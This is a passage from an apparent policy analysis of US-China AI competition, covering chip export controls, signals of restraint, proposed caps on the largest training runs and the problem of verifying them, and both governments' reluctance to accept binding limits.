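Better signals may achieve little if Beijing has understood the policy correctly. In June 2026 Bessent said that China getting ahead was America's biggest risk in AI (Seth 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). After Shenzhen he said again that American companies had to keep their lead. BIS's explanation of the November rule also suggests that this is the aim. A spokesman who called the restrictions a narrow military precaution would only make Beijing trust him less. Bresnick adds that strict controls would hardly speed up China's drive for its own chips, because it already expects to lose access to American ones.

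This argument is right about containment, since no announcement will persuade Beijing that Washington does not care who leads in AI. But the Soviet Union lived with containment for four decades. The greater danger is that a target comes to see the restrictions as strangulation or preparation for attack, and signals can still affect that. In Arvia and Belmark's model, a declining state's choice depended on how it expected the stronger state to treat it, so the useful promises concern how large the lead will get and what Washington will do with it. Bessent's phrase "de-risk, not to decouple" is a weak promise of this kind. A sliding limit on chips would be a stronger one, because Chinese buyers could see every year whether Washington had kept it.

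Even so, an American government that believed superintelligence would decide the balance of power would be reluctant to cap its lead. Triolo describes supporters of the controls who expect the winner of the race to superintelligence to be able to force regime change on the loser. Chinese officials can read these arguments too, and no licensing procedure would offset their effect.

### Limits that bind both sides

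A limit on both countries would be a more credible signal than a promise about exports, because the United States would give something up. According to Roytburg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed at the UN Security Council in September 2026 that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify each other's commitments. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Both run companies that could meet strict rules more easily than smaller competitors.

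A cap on the largest training runs would do more to ease China's fear of falling behind than a ban on AI-designed biological weapons, which would do little. The cap would first constrain whichever side was ahead, and could keep the expected shift in power small enough that waiting was safe even if each side assumed the worst about the other. Exchanging a cap for looser chip rules would also resemble the reciprocal, reversible steps of the 2013 deal with Iran.

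The obstacle is verification, because inspectors would need access to data centres that hold commercial and military secrets, and each government would worry that the other had hidden computing power. The chip controls leave China with less computing power to hide, but they also push it towards domestic chips, for which American companies have no sales records. A country that wanted a verifiable cap in five years might therefore prefer its rival to buy foreign chips now.

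Neither government is close to accepting such limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September agreement that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the same division in Shenzhen. Xi's calls for human control sound more open, but they don't commit him to any particular limit. China has also gathered 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, into its own AI cooperation organisation. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Many of those governments would see a cap that left the chip rules untouched as one more way to keep them behind.
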